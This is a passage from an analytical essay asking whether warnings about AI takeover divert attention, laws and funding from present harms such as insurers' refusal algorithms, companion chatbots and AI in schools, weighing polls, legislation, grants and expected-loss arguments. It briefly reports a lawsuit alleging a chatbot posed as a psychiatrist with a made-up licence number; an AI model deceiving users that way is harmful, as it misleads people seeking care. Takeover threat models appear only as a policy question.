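Searches for "AI extinction" also had a small peak that month, which the researchers attribute to the same news. If they are right, a story about a present-day harm led some people to look up extinction, a spillover in the opposite direction to the one critics and their opponents usually argue about.

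### Polls before and after September 2026

The takeover scare of 2023 doesn't seem to have made Americans more worried about extinction for long. On 3 April, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, 46 per cent told YouGov (2023) that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. When YouGov asked again on 20 November, after the extinction statement and months of argument, the figure was 43 per cent. If people were no more worried about extinction than before, that worry can't have replaced their other worries.

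More people were worried about AI causing human extinction by September 2026, but the increase was mainly on the left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern had risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals since 2023 but had hardly changed among conservatives. A Politico poll found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

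But SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 53 per cent already called this at least somewhat likely in October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned. The wording also matters, because someone who says she is "concerned" about extinction may think it likely, or may only mean that it would be terrible.

The most useful polls for testing the distraction claim repeat a question about ordinary harm. Quinnipiac University (2026) and Gallup (2026) have both asked Americans more than once whether AI does, or will do, more harm than good. Quinnipiac's question about daily life is especially useful because the university asked it both before and after the September warnings, most recently in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

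| Share of Americans who say | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, before September | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | – | 54% | 64% | – |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% | – |

Between March and September, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell by two points, which could easily be due to chance. In the September poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People could evidently have this concern without becoming noticeably less worried about AI in their own lives.

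These figures could also mean that the takeover scare stopped a rise in the share who expected more harm in daily life. That share had risen by 11 points in the 11 months to March 2026, and at that rate it would have reached about 61 per cent in September instead of 53. But such rises often level off by themselves, and Gallup's figures show that opinion about AI can move in either direction without a takeover scare. To separate these explanations, pollsters would need to interview the same people repeatedly and record how much takeover news each had seen.

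The September poll also gives little sign that the public was preoccupied with AI acting on its own. Three weeks after Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose people and 33 per cent chose AI agents. The question didn't mention hospitals or schools, and respondents who chose people were probably thinking of criminals or hostile governments rather than insurers.

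Americans were already worried about AI in schools before the September warnings. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose by ten percentage points, long before most people had heard of "cognitive surrender". In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 79 per cent were concerned about its effects on children's development, while 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

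Opinion on healthcare is harder to follow over time because the poll questions changed. In March 2026 Americans were divided about AI's impact on healthcare, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier, 59 per cent had told Quinnipiac University (2025) that AI would do more good than harm, but that question was about "medical advances". People who look forward to new drugs may not want a program deciding how long they can stay in a nursing home, so the change in wording could explain much of the difference.

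These figures don't show how many Americans know that insurers use programs like nH Predict, or how many more would know if news outlets had covered those programs instead of takeover warnings.

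## Whether laws, regulators and funders have been diverted

Takeover stories could divert a government without changing voters' minds, so a survey of the public wouldn't detect it. Few officials in a health ministry know much about AI. If a prime minister moved them to work on takeover risks, there might be nobody left to write rules for hospital software.

Governments publish their laws and spending, and foundations publish their grants. When a rule that would have protected patients or pupils fails, researchers can often find out who opposed it and why.

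### The order and the summit of 2023

President Biden issued his executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and it directed the health department to set up a programme for tracking clinical errors caused by AI. It also required the makers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

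Days later Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said beforehand that they didn't mean to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation, but thought existing international talks and national governments could best deal with those problems.

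Erich Grunewald read the order as evidence against the distraction claim. If fear of extinction had crowded out other concerns, one would expect the order to neglect them, but Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". She had nevertheless complained that month that talk of hypothetical harms was shifting money and legislators' attention.

He counted the summit as evidence for the claim, but weaker evidence. Extinction would affect every country, so it suits an international meeting, while a biased hospital program mostly concerns the country that uses it. For the same reason, environmental summits discuss climate change more than litter.

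Three years later, the AI Safety Institute that Britain launched at the summit still exists under another name, but the Trump administration has rescinded Biden's order, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) recounts. The government body that grew out of fear of extinction has therefore outlasted the order that dealt with bias. But the order also contained rules on powerful models, so rescinding it set back both concerns.

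### Laws on insurers, chatbots and schools

US states have continued to pass laws on AI in healthcare. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker Q3 Update* (2025) reports that 21 states passed 33 such laws in the first nine months of 2025, out of more than 250 bills. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) lists another 33 laws in 22 states, out of more than 280 bills, by about the end of July 2026, when seven legislatures were still in session.

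Some of these laws encourage the use of AI rather than protect patients, and the counts end before Coxon's resignation. Still, if the 2023 scare had made legislators lose interest in AI's effects on patients, they probably would not have introduced so many bills two and three years later.

Insurers' algorithms have been one of the main subjects of state rules on AI in healthcare. By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). At least 25 had issued guidance based on a template that insurance commissioners adopted in 2023, the year of the first big argument about whether AI could cause human extinction.

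Most of these laws require a person to take part in decisions to refuse care. In Nebraska, for example, insurers can't use AI as the only basis for refusing, delaying or changing care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Maryland's law also lets the state inspect the AI tools.

A law like Nebraska's might not have helped Gene Lokken. UnitedHealth says people already make its decisions, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. His plan was also a Medicare Advantage plan, which falls mainly under federal rules. KFF points out another large gap. Most workers insured through their jobs are in plans that their employers fund directly, and a 1974 federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules.

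Some newer laws require disclosure. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describes one in Washington State that requires annual reports on refusals involving AI, and one in Utah that makes insurers publish their approval and refusal figures. With such figures, a reporter might have noticed UnitedHealthcare's rising refusals without waiting for Senate staff to obtain internal documents.

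Legislators have acted even more widely on chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares laws on chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user. Three are in force and nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to sources of help. At least eight other state laws deal only with chatbots that offer mental health care.

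In May 2026 Pennsylvania used an older law against practising medicine without a licence to sue the company behind Character.AI. The state alleges that one of the company's chatbots claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. The state wants a court to stop this without requiring proof that a patient was hurt. No court has yet ruled that the company broke the law.

Legislators have done much less about AI's effects on learning. Most of the chatbot laws protect minors from sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence, but they would still allow a chatbot to write a pupil's essay. Ohio and Tennessee require school districts to adopt policies on AI, which leaves the difficult decisions to the districts. New York State's education department banned facial recognition in schools in September 2023, so at least one education department acted on surveillance during the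 first public scare about AI takeover.

There are two likely reasons for the gap. Strong evidence that home use of chatbots lowers exam marks came out only in the summer of 2026, when most state legislatures had finished for the year. Many politicians also want more AI in schools. President Trump signed an order in April 2025 promoting it as a way to prepare pupils for work. Politicians who see chatbots as essential job training are unlikely to restrict them, whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

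### Laws on the most powerful models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are much rarer. California and New York require their developers to disclose safety information. In 2026, Connecticut passed protections for employees of these companies who report dangers.

The three states with laws on frontier AI have also done more than most about present-day harms. All three have laws on companion chatbots, and Connecticut put its chatbot rules and its whistleblower protections in the same bill. If legislators had to choose between the two subjects, we would expect these states to have done less about present-day harms. This doesn't prove that attention to one subject leads to action on the other, because a large or active legislature may pass more laws about everything.

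California allows a closer comparison because the same governor decided on bills about present-day harms and bills about catastrophic risks. On 28 September 2024, Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring a doctor or other qualified professional to make an insurer's decisions about medical necessity. The next day he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a law on frontier models and another on companion chatbots, about two weeks apart. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the legislature then passed bills covering employers, healthcare providers, chatbots and AI developers in its 2026 session.

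Counting laws can mislead, since one bill on frontier AI might take up more of a committee's time than ten bills on medical chatbots. But federal bodies have spent time on ordinary chatbots too. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and their effects on children. That November, a House subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots, and advisers to the Food and Drug Administration discussed chatbots that people use for mental health.

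The timing of Connecticut's rules on insurers is also slight evidence against diversion. On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned, the state announced how insurers may use AI in its employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). Officials must have started work on the rules earlier, but the scare didn't stop them from publishing.

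### Rules that failed or shrank

The most important setbacks to rules on present-day AI harms seem to have had causes other than politicians' attention to AI takeover, which makes the distraction claim harder to believe.

Colorado lost the most legal protection. In 2024 it passed a broad law that required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and organisations that use AI in important decisions to assess its effects. Governor Jared Polis had doubts when he signed it, and legislators tried several times to rewrite it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and a court suspended enforcement. The next month Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one that drops both requirements and exempts most of what hospitals, doctors and health insurers do.

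xAI's lawsuit argued that the law violated free speech, was too vague, interfered with interstate trade and denied equal protection. None of these arguments relied on fear of extinction. The lawsuit does fit the suspicion that people who warn of catastrophe also fight ordinary regulation, since Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. In 2026 Colorado also passed separate laws on chatbots, therapists' use of AI and refusals by insurers, which suggests that its legislators still cared about patients.

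The federal setbacks result mainly from deregulation. KFF reports that the Trump administration never finalised a rule against biased AI in Medicare Advantage that was proposed in 2024. Officials have also proposed that sellers of clinical decision software no longer have to provide a "model card", a summary of how an algorithm was built and tested. The title of that proposal includes the phrase "Deregulatory Actions to Unleash Prosperity".

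In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state laws this way, but that the threat of a lawsuit still pressures states. Many states resisted, and six months later they were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

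Sometimes the government itself introduces the disputed AI. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that officials defend WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approvals, as a way to cut fraud and costs, while doctors and patients have called it "horrendous". In June 2026 a House committee voted, with support from both parties, to stop Medicare from spending money on the trial the following year. In July a Democratic attempt to repeal it failed in the Republican Senate, where senators split along party lines in an argument about cost and bureaucracy.

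The EU's AI Act can look like a case of diversion at first, because rules added late took effect before rules planned from the start. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already classed AI that marks exams or decides admissions as high-risk, along with AI in many medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, keep records and let people oversee the system. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added rules for powerful general-purpose models. Those rules took effect in August 2025, while the rules for exam software were due in August 2026 and those for medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for exam software to as late as December 2027 and those for medical devices to as late as August 2028.

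Under that proposal, the rules might not apply to exam software until more than two years after they began to apply to the newest chatbots. But the Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards weren't ready and that businesses needed relief from regulation. The Act has banned most emotion-recognition software in schools since February 2025, six months before any of its rules on general-purpose models took effect. Fear of powerful models led lawmakers to add a chapter to the Act, but they kept the chapters that cover clinics and schools.

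| Setback | Most likely causes | Is there a sign that takeover stories contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order rescinded | New president, deregulation | No, the rules on powerful models went too |
| Medicare Advantage bias rule not finalised | Deregulation | No |
| Colorado's law narrowed | Lawsuits, federal pressure, the governor's doubts | No |
| EU delay proposed for exam software and medical devices | Unfinished standards, pressure from business | Little |
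| British institute stops focusing on bias | National security | Possibly |

This method can only show that other causes are enough to explain the known legislative defeats. It can't detect a bill that was never written because the person who would have written it was working on AI takeover instead.

### The "visibility gap"

Britain provides the best evidence for diversion. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that the British summit and the G7's AI talks (the Hiroshima process) concentrated on speculative catastrophes while researchers were documenting real harm. They call this a "visibility gap". Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research.

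Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, with bias and discrimination among the most common subjects. The review supports half of their argument, because it shows that governments had plenty of research on present-day harms to draw on. It doesn't measure what governments did with that research. Its newest paper dates from October 2023, before the summit, and the review didn't count laws, budgets or officials.

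The subjects a summit leaves out matter less if governments deal with them elsewhere, as the British organisers said they would. But the summit also decided which permanent bodies Britain set up, which makes the omissions more important. The new AI Safety Institute hired experts to test powerful models. Its early plans included AI's effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. They wanted it to concentrate on serious dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This is close to an ideal example for a critic, because a public body narrowed its work and dropped bias but continued to study loss of control, which covers AI takeover.

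However, ministers gave security as their reason, and most of the dangers they listed involve people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control. Takeover stories may have made it easier to set up the institute in 2023, but they explain its change of direction less well. Without those stories, the government might have set up no institute, rather than one that checked hospital software for bias.

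The Turing Institute's experience also suggests that national security is shaping research priorities. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to make defence and security its priority and linked its future funding to the change. Researchers who had complained that speculative dangers were hiding real harms now had to worry about a minister's demand for more military work.

The US government made a similar choice on 2 June 2026, when an order by President Trump set up a voluntary scheme that lets officials examine the most advanced models before release, and told agencies to improve their defences against hackers. The order mentions hospitals only as possible targets of cyberattacks, and Manatt Health expects it to have little effect on healthcare. Trump, who opposed most regulation of AI, made an exception for powerful models out of concern for national security rather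 than fear of an AI takeover.

*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a version of the complaint that withstands these objections better. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but argues that outsized attention to superintelligence weakens the governance of the capable models people already use. Its concern is that officials will prepare for a future system and put off dealing with current ones. The June order only partly fits this concern, since it applies to models that companies are about to release.

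### Grants

Grunewald also checked whether foundations had moved their money. He looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of AI ethics, to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People, and DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded.

| Recipient | Ford, 2021 | Ford, August 2023 | MacArthur, 2021 | MacArthur, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m (5 years) | $1.33m (3 years) | – | $0.50m (2 years) |
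| AI for the People | $0.30m | – | $0.20m (2 years) | $0.35m (2 years) |
| DAIR | $1.00m (3 years) | $1.10m (2 years) | $1.00m (2 years) | – |

The grants in the table add up to $3.07 million for 2021 and $3.28 million for 2023, an increase of 7 per cent. American prices rose by about 12 per cent over the same period, so the total fell slightly in real terms. These figures fit Grunewald's conclusion that the organisations weren't finding it harder to raise money, but they don't show that funders had become more generous.

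Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been preparing its August 2023 grants before the scare began. Grunewald accepts this, and thinks the figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow decline.

Later pledges make a decline in funding less likely. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the British summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying when they would spend it. In October 2025 another group of ten, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, through an initiative called Humanity AI, which has education as one of its priorities. These totals may overstate the new money, because foundations sometimes count grants they would have made anyway.

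Funding for work on existential risk has grown too. Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder in that field, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over the next five months. These totals don't show which side is getting more money, because one is a five-year pledge covering many subjects and the other is a single call for research proposals.

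The totals also come mostly from different donors. Ford and MacArthur have long funded civil rights, while many donors to existential-risk work came to AI through worries about humanity's long-term future. If takeover stories disappeared, those donors might fund pandemic prevention rather than audits of hospital software. The case for diversion would be stronger if a single foundation had cut its grants on bias and increased those on takeover. Researchers could look for this by tracking every foundation that funded AI ethics before 2023, but nobody seems to have done so.

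### The midterm elections of 2026

Fear of an AI takeover had not displaced other worries about AI in American politics by the elections of November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon's warning. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

Voters were especially hostile to data centres. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that they voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Both may be true, since a voter can call several issues major, and the poll combined worry about AI with worry about electricity bills.

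Campaign money gives critics more support. Groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections, by Gage's count. The technology industry's network spent $27.9 million, and groups wanting stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in a network that wants stricter rules mainly for the companies building the most powerful models. The AI ethics camp, which includes many of the people who study bias in hospitals, spent nothing.

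That imbalance could matter for years, because members of Congress remember who helped them. But it doesn't follow that ethics groups would otherwise have had more money. Anthropic and its employees were never likely to fund campaigns about Medicare refusals. Some of the $44.4 million also came from people with more immediate concerns. For example, Guardrails Alliance, which opposed the industry's candidates, received money from two unions that represent teachers and professors.

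The industry's spending suggests that rules against AI takeover and rules against present-day harms have the same opponents. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that were trying to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who proposed them. A campaign against state regulation threatens both rules on frontier models and rules on school chatbots. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that public hostility was forcing such groups to change tactics by late October. People who fear takeover may have helped patients and pupils a little by paying to defeat the industry's candidates.

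Congress's next steps could still support the distraction claim. Hashim expects the large new Democratic majorities to pass a strong law on frontier models early in 2027, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful systems. If that happens, Congress will have acted on frontier models before the jobs, bills and children that voters complained about.

The effect on patients and pupils would depend on what else the law contained. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but would still let states regulate how people use those models. State laws on insurers' algorithms would probably survive, but states might find it harder to make companies design safer chatbots for children.

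Patients could gain more from clear rules on who pays when AI injures someone. States introduced about 20 bills on this in the first seven months of 2026 and passed none. One in California would stop a software company from escaping blame by arguing that a doctor should have overruled its program. Hashim thinks the new Congress may consider making developers liable even when nobody can prove they were careless. If a law on frontier AI included that rule, fear of takeover would have helped injured patients sue.

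## How to weigh present harms against the risk of takeover

People who agree that attention is limited and that both dangers are real can still disagree about how to divide that attention. Geoffrey Hinton says that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", but he thinks the more serious threat is that machines could replace humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who quotes Hinton and works mainly on preventing takeover, argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that the dispute largely depends on whether the takeover risk is real. If takeover is a "ghost story", as Meredith Whittaker has called it, money spent on preventing it would do more good elsewhere.

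Someone who is sure the risk of takeover is real still has to decide how much another year of work would reduce it. They also have to decide whether patients already harmed by software should be helped first, however large the expected harm from a takeover.

The time gap between present harms and a possible takeover matters less than it used to. In 2020 researchers usually expected the critical advances in AI to be decades away, but by 2024 many expected them within ten years. Häggström therefore wants people to stop calling takeover a "long-term" risk. If the people Coxon described are right and takeover comes by the end of the decade, a ten-year-old who is learning less today because of a chatbot would still be at school.

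### Multiplying the chance by the harm

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with a common injury is by expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot with a 1 per cent chance of giving wrong medical advice. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. That is far too high as a forecast, because most wrong advice never leads to a claim. If one mistake in a hundred led to one, the expected cost would be $50.

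Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI takeover kills all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 80 million deaths. Faulty hospital software that killed 10,000 people a year would take 8,000 years to kill as many.

The figure of 80 million deaths in this example is an average over a 99 per cent chance that no one dies and a 1 per cent chance that everyone does. That average changes in proportion to the probability. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent would make it over 800 million, while a chance of one in a million would make it 8,000.

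### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics of takeover warnings overlook a basic rule of safety. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2024) uses his title, *Big bang, low bar*, as a slogan for this rule and accuses *Nature*'s editors of forgetting it.

Hospitals already consider how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. An emergency department treats many people with chest pain as possible heart attack patients, although most turn out not to be, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

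Price's main example of breaking the rule is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets, had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. The night before the launch, they spent hours arguing for a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

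Price takes a better standard from airlines, which make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He suggests this accident rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. A 1 per cent risk would be 100,000 times higher.

The comparison is flawed because the airline figure is a risk per flight, and it isn't clear what counts as a flight in AI. It could be one new model, one year, or the whole development of superintelligence. But even if the limit were a thousand times looser, a 1 per cent risk would still be far above it.

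One objection is that the rule would let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks it is that the mugger will keep his promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make the trade seem worthwhile.

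Price replies that people have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give for disaster are "very far from tiny". He cites a 2021 survey, and Hubinger's estimate also supports this.

The reply works only if those estimates are credible, since a mugger can claim a 10 per cent chance as easily as a tiny one. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Price accepts that major figures are on both sides, but argues that the burden of proof falls on those who dismiss the danger, because they would do far more damage if they were wrong.

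Price's principle is a good reason not to ignore takeover altogether, but a newspaper or a health ministry can't use it to decide how much attention takeover should get. It also doesn't justify neglecting injuries that have already happened. Price wants people to work on both problems, and compares concentrating on either one alone to tying a hand behind one's back.

### What one more programme would achieve

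A funder choosing its next grant needs to know how much harm that grant would prevent, which may have little to do with the total size of the danger. If a programme to correct hospital software would certainly save 1,000 patients, a programme against takeover would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1,000 divided by eight billion, or 1.25 in ten million, to save as many lives on average. A chance of 1 per cent would fall to 0.9999875 per cent.

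Takeover often comes out ahead in comparisons with present harms because a small reduction in its risk sounds easy to achieve, but nobody could measure such a small change. A hospital can count the patients affected before and after it corrects its software. If the world survives, nobody will know whether a particular grant for research on preventing takeover helped.

The grant might also backfire, for instance by helping companies build more powerful models sooner. If the grant is as likely to raise the chance of extinction by two in ten million as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero.

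The table shows how many lives a programme against takeover would save on average, depending on how likely extinction is and how much of that risk the programme removes.

| Chance of extinction | Programme removes a millionth of the risk | Programme removes a ten-thousandth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 80,000 |
| 1% | 80 | 8,000 |
| 0.01% | Fewer than 1 | 80 |

Someone who thinks extinction is 10 per cent likely should still choose the hospital programme, with its 1,000 patients, if the takeover programme would remove only a millionth of the risk. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent should choose the takeover programme if it would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk. Their choices differ because they disagree about how much of the risk the money can remove, but they could easily spend hours arguing about how likely extinction is.

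Both sides have a harder case to make once costs are counted. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria, so $1 billion would save 200,000 people. A $1 billion programme to prevent AI takeover would have to cut the chance of extinction by 25 in a million to match that. Many projects to improve hospital software would also save fewer people per dollar than bed nets. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, from Into AI Safety, he says he wants people to spend more time and money on today's most pressing global problems. Judged by lives saved per dollar, those problems may have little to do with AI.

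The first person to work on a problem usually achieves more than the thousandth. A hospital's first audit may find the worst errors and its tenth almost nothing, and research on takeover probably has diminishing returns too. So even someone who is sure that one danger is much bigger has a reason to fund work on both.

### People who haven't been born

Some philosophers also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Nick Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> more lives over the next billion years. On that estimate, cutting extinction risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which defends this kind of argument, mentions an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future people. If these estimates are used, almost any work against extinction seems to do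 more good than almost any work in a hospital.

Thorstad argues that such calculations greatly exaggerate what anyone today can do. To live for another billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk of extinction can be only about two in a million per century. Experts Thorstad cites put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. Bostrom's seemingly tiny improvement would therefore require making this century and every later one tens of thousands of times safer.

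The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on what else might kill everyone. Humanity could expect to survive only about four more full centuries if the risk from all causes stayed at 20 per cent per century, but about 99 if it stayed at 1 per cent. Preventing a takeover saves far fewer future people in the first case, because something else would probably wipe them out soon. People who are pessimistic about every danger should therefore expect less benefit from removing one. The main exception is when the risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, a possibility that Thorstad mostly leaves aside.

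These corrections don't affect the figure of 80 million deaths, which counts only people alive today. A critic would have to dispute the 1 per cent to reject that figure, but could reject spending money to prevent takeover just by showing that the money wouldn't reduce the risk.

### What the dead and the injured are owed

By expected loss, saving 1,000 people for certain can be worth the same as a tiny chance of saving eight billion. Many people would choose the certain rescue because the gamble will almost certainly make no difference. Thorstad lists dislike of risk and dislike of gambles with unknown odds as respectable reasons for this choice. But cautious people may also want to prevent the worst outcome first. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to deal with a superintelligence. By contrast, a hospital that finds an error in its software can correct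 it for later patients, though that doesn't help a patient who has already died.

Another reason to put present harms first is that someone has already wronged their victims, if the victims' accounts are right, and may owe them something. Edgerly, for example, spent several weeks in avoidable pain after Medicare's reviewers at first refused a back injection. The fact that we can name these victims is not a further reason, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them too.

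In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Joy Buolamwini (2023) writes that she doesn't believe AI systems threaten human existence as superintelligent agents. She points instead to robots used in policing and to software that wrongly identifies people as criminal suspects. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, says that most people in the technology industry don't have to worry about being denied parole because of a racist algorithm, or a job or loan because of a sexist one. Expected loss counts deaths but leaves out who bears the risk and who profits from it.

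Justice is a strong argument for addressing present harms first when a company or government caused them. If UnitedHealth wrongly stopped paying for Gene Lokken's care, it couldn't make up for that by funding research on AI takeover. The argument is weaker for a foundation that has harmed nobody and is choosing its next grant. Thorstad mentions a view that duties to repair past wrongs come before duties to people in the far future, which would limit the foundation too. But takeover might kill people who are alive now, so even that view doesn't settle which grant the foundation should make.

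Some critics reject the arithmetic itself. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that human dignity isn't a quantity that a large enough number can outweigh. Loi and colleagues also object that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from experts' opinions, whereas we know how often a coin lands heads from many tosses. They suspect that such calculations favour disasters that are easy to model. For example, violations of human rights could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as a rogue AI, yet it gets far less attention.

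Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that when doing nothing is also a choice, people have to use the judgements they have. He is right that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that spends nothing on takeover risk is acting as if the chance were negligible.

Rough numbers can still mislead when people average them. If one expert puts the chance of takeover at 10 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, and the second expert has had almost no influence on it. A funder who relies on averages will tend to follow whoever gives the highest number. It is safer to work out how likely takeover would have to be, and how much a programme would have to reduce the risk, for that programme to be the better choice.

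Extra effort is also generally more likely to reduce present harms than the risk of takeover. Ziad Obermeyer's team found why a program was underestimating the needs of sick Black patients and built a better version. Hubinger, by contrast, says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But a known remedy doesn't help if nobody applies it, as the rise in Humana's refusals after Medicare's reminder suggests.

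A full comparison would also include AI's benefits, as Jecker recommends. If a medical tool would save 2,000 lives a year, a law that delayed it by six months would lead to 1,000 deaths. To make up for them, the law would have to cut the chance of extinction by 1.25 in ten million. But a pause on training the most powerful models might not delay such tools much, since programs that help read breast scans are already in use.

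### Counting lost learning

A calculation that counts only deaths leaves out lost learning, even if 50 million pupils never learn to write an essay. To include that loss, someone has to decide how it compares with loss of life.

Exam marks aren't enough to weigh harm to education against the risk of takeover. A 20 per cent fall in marks in a Chinese county doesn't mean that pupils lost a fifth of their education, let alone a fifth of everything education gives them. Economists could estimate how much less the pupils will earn as adults, but lower wages are only part of the loss to someone who can't follow a contract or an argument in a newspaper.

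The comparison depends heavily on how much of a life each present harm is judged to be worth. Suppose 50 million pupils each suffer a loss worth 1 per cent of a life. Together they lose the equivalent of 500,000 lives, which matches the expected deaths from a rise of about six in 100,000 in the chance of human extinction. If each loss is worth only 0.01 per cent of a life, the total falls to 5,000 lives. Nobody has measured the true percentage, and it isn't clear how anyone could.

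It may also be wrong to add up the losses. Many people would say that no number of slightly worse educations is as bad as one death, and Thorstad includes doubts about this kind of addition among the possible objections to prioritizing extinction prevention. On that view, governments should protect learning because they owe every child an education, and they don't need to measure its value in lives.

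Unlike death, lost learning can be reversed if somebody notices in time. The damage in China took more than three years to come to light, and some of the pupils had left school by then. A newspaper or education ministry that notices such damage a year earlier could do a lot of good, so even people who are much more afraid of takeover have a reason to pay steady attention to schools.

### Attempts to join the two concerns

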